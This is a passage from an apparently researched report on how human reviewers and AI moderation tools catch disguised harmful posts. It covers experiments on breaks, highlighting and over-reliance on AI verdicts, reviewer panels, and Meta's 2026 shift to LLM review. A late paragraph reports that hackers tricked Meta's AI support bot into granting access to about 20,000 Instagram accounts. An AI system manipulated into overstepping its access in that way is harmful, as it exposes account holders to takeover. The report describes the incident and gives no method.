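A rise of 3.2 percentage points after a single repetition is small, though Lin and colleagues point to other research in which the effect grew with further exposure. If the same happens at work, moderators could start approving familiar falsehoods, and filters trained on their decisions would become less accurate. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because rating how interesting a headline is draws attention away from whether it is true, while reviewers at work are already looking for something wrong. The results are also more relevant to misinformation than to coded insults, which a reviewer can miss without believing anything false.

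### Breaks and softened content

Two experiments tested ways to make moderation less tiring. In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022), 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, judged social media posts for about 45 minutes. The abstract lists 200 posts, but the description of the method lists 400. After every 20 posts, participants could take a 30-second break. During the breaks, one group saw pictures of baby animals, another saw beautiful landscapes, and a third saw only the words "Take a break!"

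Looking at pleasant pictures during breaks didn't help. Among people with more than two years' experience, both kinds of picture were associated with more fatigue and emotional distress than the plain message. Cook and colleagues suggest that for these moderators, doing nothing in a break may be better than looking at something pleasant. Participants picked one of three links to enter the study, so the groups were not truly random. The experiment also can't show whether breaks themselves are useful, because all three groups had them. Participants made hundreds of decisions, but the results cover only their stress, fatigue and distress, so they don't show whether participants became less accurate.

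Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *HateBuffer*. They built a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. Eighty people, split into groups of 20, each judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Eleven of the participants had worked or volunteered as moderators.

| What participants saw | Recall | Average time for 100 comments |
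|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.62 | 18.1 minutes |
| Target hidden | 0.54 | 18.1 minutes |
| Offensive phrases softened | 0.67 | 26.1 minutes |
| Both, with the option to reveal the original | 0.71 | 25.2 minutes |

Fatigue rose in every group, and softened wording did not reduce the rise. But people who saw softened comments rated the hate as less severe, and many felt that the softened wording protected them.

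Recall was slightly higher with softened wording, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.173). Individuals varied so much that, in the group that saw the original comments, one person caught 5% of the hateful ones and another caught 98%. Recall in that group was 0.09 lower than in the best group, a gap about as large as its standard error.

If the gain is real, extra time per comment may explain it. Both groups with higher recall spent about 15 seconds or more on each comment, compared with 11 in the other two. Moderators working under a quota might not have those extra seconds. We also can't tell whether recall fell as people tired, because Park and colleagues give one figure for the whole task. Hiding a comment's target seems especially risky for disguised content, since the target may be the only clue that an innocent-looking phrase is an insult. The group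 with hidden targets had the lowest recall, although that too may be due to chance.

Facebook lets moderators blur images or remove their colour, and Park and colleagues describe earlier research in which such changes improved people's mood without making their judgments less accurate. But *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026) reports two newer studies in which neither change meaningfully reduced the distress of looking at negative images, even when participants chose the altered version themselves. Blurring could also affect which disguises a reviewer notices, since it makes large hidden shapes easier to see but can erase small ones.

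## What helps reviewers catch disguised content?

Rest and extra time help reviewers make better use of what they know and can see, but they don't reveal what an unfamiliar phrase means. An aid works against disguise if it shows the reviewer what the disguise hides, such as the second meaning of a code, a hidden word in a picture, or the page that customers see when they follow a link. Most of the aids that researchers have tested instead provide a machine's verdict, a highlighted phrase or another person's vote. These help only when they are based on something the reviewer missed or didn't know.

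### Google's trial

The main field evidence comes from Thomas and colleagues, who tested LLMs alongside Google's own reviewers. They began with 50,000 English comments. Reviewers had approved 10,000 and found 10,000 that violated each of four policies, on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation. The best general set-up agreed with the reviewers on 90% to 98% of comments, depending on the policy.

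The paper describes five ways to combine a model with reviewers. The model can clear obviously harmless items before anyone sees them, act on obvious violations without waiting for a reviewer, or judge a whole queue alone. It can also help reviewers while they decide or check their verdicts afterwards.

Google then tried two of these on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were unfounded. For 30 days, a model judged a sample of 2,700 items alongside the reviewers. Its judgments did not decide any reports during this run. The 41.5% automation figure in the paper's conclusion is therefore an estimate of how much of the queue the model could have cleared while still passing 95.1% of the violating items to reviewers.

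If 10% of the 2,700 items were violating, the model would have cleared about 1,120 items, including 13 violations. The share of violating items in the remaining queue would have risen from 10% to 16%, and reviewers would have had about 70% more time for each item. But the 13 violations it cleared would probably include more than their share of disguised ones, because the model clears items that look harmless. The estimate also leaves out any violations that the reviewers didn't recognise.

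In the second pilot, the model highlighted the words that had led to its verdict. Reviewers who volunteered for the feature used it for two weeks on more than 500 items. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11 compared with the previous two weeks, with no significant change in speed. The pilot had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier items. Google also scored the verdicts with its existing quality checks, which may miss the same disguises that reviewers miss.

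Highlighting helps most when the reviewer would otherwise overlook the harmful part, such as one threatening sentence in a long, friendly comment. It doesn't explain coded language, although a highlighted everyday word might prompt the reviewer to look it up. The model can also miss harmful content, and its accuracy fell on longer comments, perhaps because it gave too little weight to short violating passages.

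Thomas and colleagues also checked 500 of the human labels. Of the 100 approved comments in this sample, they thought 8 broke a policy and another 15 might have, depending on context they couldn't see. They disagreed with at most 2% of the labels in each violating group. This fits the idea that reviewers' mistakes are mostly violations they let through, but the sample is small, and the researchers had less training and context than the reviewers.

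The models in this trial, from Google's PaLM 2 family, are long out of date. A November 2026 system for reviewing AI-made product advertisements is a closer guide to current tools, though it checks for faulty videos, not abuse. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports that five reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about how the product looked. When people labelled ads without seeing the findings, only 46% of the AI's flags matched a defect they had marked. The AI may have pointed out real defects that unaided people overlook, or the reviewers may have trusted it too much. The two figures come from different sets of labels, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

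In an experiment at Snapchat, highlighting harmful phrases made working moderators faster but not significantly more accurate. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Moderators took 1.34 seconds (7.4%) less per post when the harmful phrases were highlighted and labelled, for instance as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. Quoting the rule the post supposedly broke made no difference. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with a wrong explanation. About 90% of the posts were hateful, and experienced moderators may have needed little help to recognise them.

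Highlighting may also make the work less unpleasant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, found that crowd workers who saw highlighted words felt less discomfort than those who saw only the tweets, perhaps because they could skip the rest of the text. This is risky with disguised posts because their meaning often depends on context.

### When the machine calls an item harmless

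The Snapchat experiment presented every post as a violation, so it can't show what happens when a machine wrongly clears a post. This is the more likely error with disguised content, and the best evidence on it comes from medicine. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists working without AI missed 2.7% of abnormal X-rays. When an AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the same radiologists missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI's results.

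Reading an AI-written argument that hate speech is harmless can also make people rate it as less hateful. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 crowd workers to rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5. Hateful tweets averaged 3.96 without an explanation and 3.57 with a short GPT-3 argument that they were harmless. Longer step-by-step arguments had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. GPT-3's writing is weak by current standards, so a newer model might be more persuasive.

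Experts seem to resist bad advice better than crowd workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on a machine and four that did not. All four of those tested experts on work like their own. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the AI missed a fracture and most of the radiologists correctly disagreed with it on 52 occasions. That count excludes any misses that most of them accepted. Experts who can see a fracture have a reason to overrule the machine, which reviewers lack when content is disguised in a code they don't know.

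People can also trust a machine too little. In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public gave their own answer before seeing an AI's. They switched to a wrong answer in only 9% of trials, and ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to review default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who don't respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. The AI outperformed unaided people on every requirement in that task, so its advice was worth following.

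Following wrong advice does no harm if the person would have been wrong anyway. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, yet on the questions the AI got wrong they did no worse than people without help. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know a code loses nothing by trusting a machine that also misses it, but that trust does harm when the reviewer would have recognised the code alone.

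An invented example shows when displaying a machine's verdict is worthwhile. Suppose reviewers recognise 30% of disguised items unaided, 60% when the machine flags the item and 15% when it calls the item harmless. If the machine flags a share *r* of the disguised items, then

reviewers' recall = 0.60 × *r* + 0.15 × (1 − *r*)

Reviewers' recall would be above 30% only if the machine flags more than a third of the disguised items. In the tests of hidden characters described earlier, leading vision-language models read about 4% unaided and roughly half or more when they also had coarser copies of the picture. Recall would fall to about 17% with a machine that flags 4% and rise to 37.5% with one that flags half.

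A platform could show reviewers the content that an automated system flags without telling them what it has cleared, but reviewers who get used to seeing flags may take a missing flag as a sign that the content is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and task monitoring, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag.

The effort needed to disagree also affects what reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more mistakes. Bonus payments had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a reviewer can agree with "harmless" in one click but has to choose a rule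 and write a reason to disagree, the extra work discourages disagreement.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI tool can show reviewers the evidence it found without showing its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine forms of help on people checking whether AI-written sentences were true. On the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, only a list of search results and quotations improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the list raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the list and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help when it was wrong.

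Software could help reviewers catch disguised content by showing them other posts that use the same phrase, the replies underneath, a blurred copy of the picture, or the page that a customer reaches. This evidence can reveal what the disguise hides, and reviewers can judge it without relying on the software's assessment. But the software has to identify what to search for. If it doesn't detect anything odd about an everyday phrase, it may return ten innocent uses and make the reviewer more confident in the wrong verdict.

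The benefit may also fade. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people, who had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Professional moderators have had even more practice. But while practice makes people better at checking facts, practising on old codes can't teach a moderator what a new one means, so evidence about new codes might stay useful for longer.

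An AI tool can also give reviewers arguments for several possible answers instead of a single verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with members of the public who were reporting illegal posts under German law. One group of 150 saw the AI's choice of legal provision with a short reason. Another 150 saw points for and against several provisions. When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 46% of the first group and 74% of the second still chose the right one. When it favoured the right one, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204. All the AI's mistakes were about which law a post broke, so the experiment doesn't show whether balanced arguments would help people catch a harmful post that the AI had called harmless.

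Wang and colleagues' results suggest that showing people arguments on both sides might prevent the damage done by one-sided explanations, but doesn't help them see more than they would on their own. When people saw both sides, their average rating of hateful tweets was almost the same as with no explanation. Of the 300 people who got the longest pairs of arguments, 69 didn't scroll to the end, and a moderator with 15 seconds per item is unlikely to read more.

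### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 70% of disguised items and their mistakes are independent, both miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so adding the second reviewer raises the share caught from 30% to 51%. If the same feature fools both reviewers, they miss the same items, and the share caught stays close to 30%.

Real queues probably fall in between. Suppose 60 of 100 disguised items use a code that no ordinary reviewer knows, and each reviewer recognises 75% of the other 40. One reviewer then catches 30, as before. The table compares this with a queue in which each reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising any item. The specialist in the last row knows the codes and recognises 75% of all items.

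| Who reviews the 100 disguised items | Caught if mistakes are independent | Caught if no reviewer knows 60 of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 30 |
| Two reviewers, and either can flag the item | 51 | 37.5 |
| Three reviewers, by majority vote | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| One reviewer and one specialist, and either can flag the item | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Majority voting works badly for disguised content because most reviewers will probably miss the violation and outvote anyone who notices it. Voting is more useful when each reviewer would probably recognise the violation, because it corrects occasional lapses. Letting either of two reviewers flag an item means that one who notices a violation can't be outvoted, but it produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, independently of the other, together they flag almost 10%. It is therefore safer to send an item with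 one flag to a specialist than to remove it.

Raters' mistakes can be far from independent. In Jain and colleagues' data, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

Reviewers who see the same machine advice reach more similar verdicts. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used AI. That is good if the advice is right, but Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same suggestions can make their work look better than it is. A second reviewer is a better check if they decide before seeing the machine's advice or the first verdict.

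A machine can serve as the second reader because it misses different things than people do. A survey of AI in lung cancer screening, *A Systematic Review*, describes a study in which radiologists found 68 nodules that the AI missed and the AI found 91 that radiologists missed. In 89 patients, neither noticed the nodules at first. Google's data also suggest this. The LLM disagreed with the human label on 7.4% of 80,000 decisions, and Thomas and colleagues examined 400 of these cases. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and the reviewer in 43%. In one case, the model recognised a Nazi number code in a friendly-looking comment that a reviewer had approved. In others, it missed a likely slur and a false election claim written in shorthand. On the other three policies, reviewers were right more often than the model.

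When a model and a reviewer disagree, the content is therefore worth checking again. But the paper suggests taking a majority vote among further reviewers, who could outvote the model when it has detected a code they don't know.

### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Reviewing everything twice roughly doubles the work, so Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built Venire, a tool that picks out the cases most in need of a second opinion. It uses a Reddit community's moderation log to predict how each moderator would vote on a new comment. It recommends a panel when it predicts a split vote or when most of the team would probably overrule the moderator who is deciding. Panel members can see the tool's predictions, but they can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

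Koshy and colleagues simulated this with about 16,000 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, after training the tool on other comments from the same collection. They drew one rating as the first decision, added a second for cases sent to a panel, and used a third to break ties. The most effective rule sent a case to a panel when the first decision differed from the majority the tool predicted. With just over 30% of cases going to panels, the final decisions matched the five raters' majority almost as often as they would have if every case had gone to a panel. For 200 comments judged under a real community's rule against rudeness, getting that close required sending about 60% of cases to panels.

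Selecting cases for further review by how likely they were to divide people worked less well. It revealed more disagreements than random selection, but on the toxicity data it didn't bring decisions closer to the majority view, because when opinion is evenly divided, a third vote is about equally likely to go either way.

Venire makes moderators more consistent with each other, which helps with borderline rudeness but can reinforce a shared mistake about disguised content. If most of the team doesn't know a code, the tool predicts that they will approve the comment and doesn't recommend a panel. If one moderator knows the code and removes the comment, the tool predicts that the others would disagree and recommends a vote, which the informed moderator may well lose. The scoring also treats the majority as correct.

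The tool's notes feature may matter more here than its votes. Moderators can attach a message to a case, so one who recognizes a code can explain it to the rest of the panel in a sentence. One moderator in the preliminary interviews suggested drawing panels from a "sister community", since members of one team might all agree anyway. The moderator also warned that an answer after three days comes too late to matter.

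### Specialists and shared knowledge

Specialists catch disguised content that a second ordinary reviewer often misses, because they have knowledge that the disguise relies on reviewers lacking. In the monkey emoji cases, Meta's specialists reached the right verdict on two posts that its reviewers had approved. But they looked only after the Oversight Board had taken up the cases, so they already had reason to suspect a problem. Two reversals are also too few to show how often specialists would spot such posts in an ordinary review queue.

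It is harder to get the right items to specialists, because a reviewer won't refer a post that seems innocent. Platforms can send specialists the items that a model and a reviewer classified differently, items that several users have reported, and a random sample of what reviewers released. In the invented example of a million posts, reviewers released about 9,740 escalated items, of which 158 were disguised violations. Specialists who rechecked a random 5% would read about 490 items, eight of them disguised, and at 75% recall would recognise six. Six removals are few for that much work, but each could reveal a code or trick that the platform could then search for among the other 9,250 items, explain to reviewers, and turn into known-answer items.

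Outside experts, such as researchers who follow an extremist group or people whom a code targets, can fill gaps in the knowledge of a company's own specialists. They need to see enough of the surrounding material to judge, which may include private information about users. One member of a targeted group can't speak for all of it, as the disagreements over reclaimed slurs showed. It makes sense for the platform to ask such experts what a phrase means and who uses it, and then decide itself whether a particular post breaks its rules.

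Hashes shared between companies, such as those in the industry's database of terrorist images, help filters find copies of a known picture but not a new picture with the same hidden meaning. To help reviewers or LLMs recognize new items, companies have to share an explanation or a set of judged examples. OpenAI's tip to Meta about fake personas was useful in this way because it gave Meta a reason to look at an Instagram account that might otherwise have seemed ordinary.

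Google's experiments give a rough idea of how much judged examples can help a model and how much a wrong one can harm it. When Thomas and colleagues gave their larger model the five most similar comments that reviewers had already judged, its accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher on harassment than with five fixed examples, but half a point lower on election misinformation. When they deliberately reversed the verdict on one of the five similar comments, accuracy on election misinformation fell to 4.6 points below that with fixed examples. A shared collection that includes disguised posts wrongly labelled harmless could therefore spread one company's mistake to the others.

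## Should AI systems replace human reviewers?

The AI tools in the trials above advised reviewers, checked their verdicts or handled easy items for them. In 2026 Meta began using LLMs to make decisions that reviewers used to make. This could let more disguised content through if the models miss it and people who could recognise it no longer see it.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies. Meta had thousands of contractors around the world and did not say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

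In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let AI take the lead only where a system has consistently beaten existing methods in all its tests. People still write the rules, evaluate the systems and have the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta singles out two kinds of work for AI, the repetitive review of graphic content and any area where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Drug sellers and scammers have strong reasons to disguise their posts, so much of the disguised content on Meta's platforms would go to AI.

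Meta said in March that the change would take a few years, but in June the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review. By the end of 2026 they were to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). That figure refers to tasks, although the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) suggests that nine in ten reviewers would lose their jobs. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied that and said the aim was better moderation.

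It is harder to tell how many reviewers have lost their jobs to AI. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the cuts reached its integrity teams, which work against disinformation, hate speech and harassment. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a particular team and found that the whole team no longer existed.

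In 2025, before the March announcement, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract with Meta. On 15 September 2026 a minority union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it called retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The court has not yet decided why the jobs were cut, so it is too early to count all 2,062 as replaced by AI.

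TikTok is also cutting moderation teams in Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of workers. The companies are turning to AI but also moving some of the work to people in other places. This could make disguised content harder to catch, since reviewers far from the users may not know their slang. We found no TikTok figures comparing its LLMs with its reviewers.

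### Meta's performance figures

Meta has published or given reporters the following results.

| What Meta measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much caught, with the rate of mistakes down by more than 60% | Its review teams |
| Scams that trick people into giving away login details | 5,000 attempts a day found and stopped | Existing review teams, none of which had caught them |
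| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports down by more than 80% for the most impersonated | Earlier user reports |
| Enforcement in general | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average | Humans |

The first three results date from March. The last comes from later tests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and Meta repeated it to the *Guardian* in November.

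In these statements Meta does not describe its test sets, list the languages they covered or say whether they included disguised content. Meta also does not give the underlying error rates, so 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 20% to 17.4% or from 1% to 0.87%. It is unclear which model produced the scores, and one model's results would not necessarily hold for another. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

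An average gain of 10% is weak evidence of how well a system catches disguised content. In the invented queue used earlier, reviewers removed 1,215 of 1,350 open violations and about 67 of 225 disguised ones, or about 1,282 in all. A system that found 10% more would remove about 1,410. That total could include all 1,350 open violations and only 60 disguised ones, fewer than the reviewers caught, or 1,185 open violations and all 225 disguised ones. The system's recall on disguised posts could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

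The solicitation result is more encouraging. People who sell sex often word their offers indirectly, so it may be the best sign in Meta's figures that AI can beat reviewers on disguised content. The AI caught twice as much as the reviewers, but Meta doesn't say whether they judged the same posts. If they did, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the solicitation. Otherwise, the AI could have caught more by scanning millions of posts that no reviewer opened, without being better at recognising solicitation. Review teams may likewise have missed the 5,000 scam attempts only because nobody sent them for review.

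Meta identifies an AI system's mistakes by comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible standard for ordinary posts, but any disguised post the reviewers miss counts as harmless. Pinterest's checks on its LLM labeller have the same weakness. To avoid it, Meta would have to include posts in the comparison whose meaning it had established in some other way, such as from a police investigation or from people who know the code.

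Meta's regular reports help only a little in answering this question. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. These figures don't separate AI decisions from human ones or count violations that stayed up. Meta also credits LLMs with closing gaps in its enforcement against adult nudity on Facebook. The prevalence of that content fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

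That fall may be real, but Meta was changing how it measures prevalence at the same time. It said in March that it was starting to use AI for this measurement and that its next reports would reflect the change. A change in labelling alone can move the figure. In late 2025 the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and review workflows. If the newly trained labellers were right, the old figure had missed about a third of the nudity. And if similar models now enforce the rules and measure the results, disguised content that fools them will escape enforcement and be left out of the prevalence figure.

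### What AI might do better

An LLM doesn't get tired or have a quota to meet by the end of a shift. If it judges each post separately, a long run of harmless posts shouldn't make it stricter, as it seems to do with people. But it may still learn some of these habits from reviewers' decisions. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, so a model that learned mainly from them would learn to be lenient.

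Language coverage is a stronger argument for AI review. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and two other co-chairs of the Oversight Board, restates this as 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a much bigger claim, because the remaining 2% of people could speak a great many small languages. Meta also doesn't say how accurate the systems are in each language. But human review often handles languages poorly. In the monkey emoji case, a fault in Meta's routing sent a Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. A model that can read both Portuguese and the reviewer's language would at least avoid that mistake.

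Meta also says the systems can keep up with quick changes in regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. This is plausible when a system has examples to learn from. In the study of extremist forums, most of an older LLM's definitions were correct when it had ten posts containing the word. After a platform learns a new code, it can give the explanation to every copy of a model at once, which is far quicker than retraining thousands of reviewers. But someone has to notice the code first, and Meta has published no test of how quickly its systems detect new ones.

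Automated moderation clearly benefits human reviewers by sparing them from horrific material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group otherwise critical of automated moderation, calls this its primary benefit. EFF adds that the people who train the AI models face similar material, so some of the harm moves to them.

Protecting reviewers from harmful material is a reason to replace them on only part of the work. Much of the harm to them comes from gore and sexual violence, which are usually obvious. Disguised posts look mild, and recognising them takes knowledge that some people have and a model may lack. A platform could therefore give the graphic queues to AI and keep reviewers on ordinary-looking posts about drugs, scams and hate. Meta is giving both kinds of work to AI, apparently because it expects software to adapt faster than reviewers to people who keep changing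 their methods. That could be right, but Meta's published results are too vague to settle it.

### What could get worse

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relates that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. One said, "It's been really a mess." An employee also said that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can fix a mistake. In June, insiders had told the *Financial Times* that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed, which Meta disputed. *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reports a similar view from a former trainer, who considers human reviewers essential.

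The employees know the systems firsthand, but most are anonymous and some have seen colleagues lose their jobs. Meta stands to save billions of dollars. Neither side has published the evidence an outsider would need to judge who is right. The employees' main complaint is about wrongful removals, but a system that removes too many harmless posts can still miss disguised harmful ones.

The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. The rise fits the employees' account. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and the totals don't show which takedowns were mistakes or whether AI made them.

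Older software gives more reason to worry about languages other than English. According to EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. LLMs understand Arabic far better than those algorithms did, so the figure is a poor guide to how LLMs would perform. But it does show that a large platform can keep using a filter that works very badly in one language.

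The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the new systems in March but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, repeats the warning in a summary of what the Board said in March. It also announces research that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, but the warning is not a finding from that access.

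Mistakes can also spread further when one system makes most of the decisions, as a Meta employee told the *Guardian*. In one example from Meta's figures, a bug more than doubled the number of harmless items the company's systems wrongly acted on during a very brief period in late 2025. Human reviewers would not all start making the same new mistake on the same day unless someone gave them the same bad instruction.

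Mistakes on disguised content are harder to notice when a single AI model repeats them than when human reviewers disagree. Suppose 1,000 accounts post close variants of one coded message, and 30% of reviewers know the code. If the posts are spread across many reviewers, they will remove about 300 and leave 700 up. A single model would probably remove nearly all of them or almost none, depending on whether it recognizes the code. Over many codes, a model that recognizes 30% of them would remove as many posts as the reviewers do. But the reviewers' conflicting decisions on near-identical posts give the platform a reason to look again, which it wouldn't have if a model passed all 1,000.

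A single correction can also fix all 1,000 decisions, so the danger depends on how long a mistake goes unnoticed. People who know the subject are the most likely to notice one. Some of the teams that Meta employees used to consult are gone. Meta says it plans to strengthen its own specialised staff, but contractors who leave take with them what they learned from years of reading posts in a particular language. Meta will also have fewer human verdicts for training and testing later models.

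X, formerly Twitter, is the nearest precedent for large staff cuts. APC cites findings by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common, and those for transgender people 62% more common, after Elon Musk took over in 2022 and cut much of the safety staff. Musk also restored suspended accounts and changed the platform's approach to moderation, so the cuts can't explain the whole rise. The terms were also openly hostile, so an LLM could easily find them.

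People can also deceive an AI system directly. Hutchinson describes a 2026 breach in which hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The bot handled account problems and did not judge posts, so the breach is not evidence of how often an AI reviewer would approve disguised content. But people already study what gets past reviewers, and they will probably study a model in the same way. A model is an easier target in one respect, because whatever fools it once will probably fool it again until someone changes it.

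### Do people and machines miss the same items?

Suppose an AI system catches a share *m* of disguised items, and people then look at everything it passed. Together they catch

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*′

where *h*′ is people's recall on the items the AI missed. It can be far from their recall on disguised items in general. If the AI catches 60 of 100 disguised items and people on their own would catch 30, the benefit of keeping them ranges from nothing to half as many again.

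| Items that people recognise | *h*′ | Caught together |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones the AI also catches | 0% | 60 |
| Ones unrelated to what the AI catches | 30% | 72 |
| Only ones the AI misses | 75% | 90 |

Combining human reviewers with AI catches more than the better of the two would alone only if they miss different items. Both can score well on average and still miss the same items, while people with a low average score can still catch items the AI misses.

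Which items people review matters as much as how well they review them. Reviewers who see only what the AI has flagged cannot raise recall. If they can also overrule the flags, and they recognise 30% of harmful items whether or not the AI flagged them, they would confirm 18 of the 60 correct flags and release the other 42. The same reviewers would catch 12 more harmful items if they checked what the AI had passed. Platforms cannot have people read everything the AI passes, but they can have them read a sample and the posts that users report.

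Limited evidence suggests that AI systems and human reviewers make different mistakes. In Google's comparison, the model and the reviewers were each right in some of the cases where they disagreed. The figures from the hidden-image tests imply that the best filter flagged about 19% of the images whose message people missed at first look and 25% of those whose message they saw, so the filter's misses were fairly close to unrelated to people's. Flagging an image when either the filter or a person detected the message would have caught 72% of the images, compared with 66% for people alone. The gain is small because the filter caught so few.

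Models trained on reviewers' decisions probably share more of the reviewers' blind spots than other models do. If reviewers repeatedly approved posts containing a certain code, a model trained on those decisions learns that the code is harmless. An LLM may have already learned the code's real meaning, because it was trained on far more text than any reviewer has read, including public explanations of many codes. Training it on the mistaken decisions would then teach it to ignore that meaning.

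The type of disguise also matters. Having both a human reviewer and an AI system check a cloaked page doesn't help until the platform can see what customers see. Software has a clearer advantage when the harm lies in a pattern across many events, as in Meta's account-takeover example. People in the group a code targets may have the advantage when the code is too new to appear in any training data.

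No published study appears to have given an LLM and trained reviewers the same disguised items and recorded which ones each missed. Meta may already have most of the data, since it compares its systems with experienced reviewers before deploying them. For each type of violation, it could publish how many items both caught, how many only the AI caught and how many only the reviewers caught. To count the items both missed, it would still need items that had been judged violating by some other means.

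### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it or leaves it up. Its main rule on human involvement, Article 20, covers complaints. Platforms, except those run by small companies, must give users at least six months to challenge a moderation decision, free of charge. They must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

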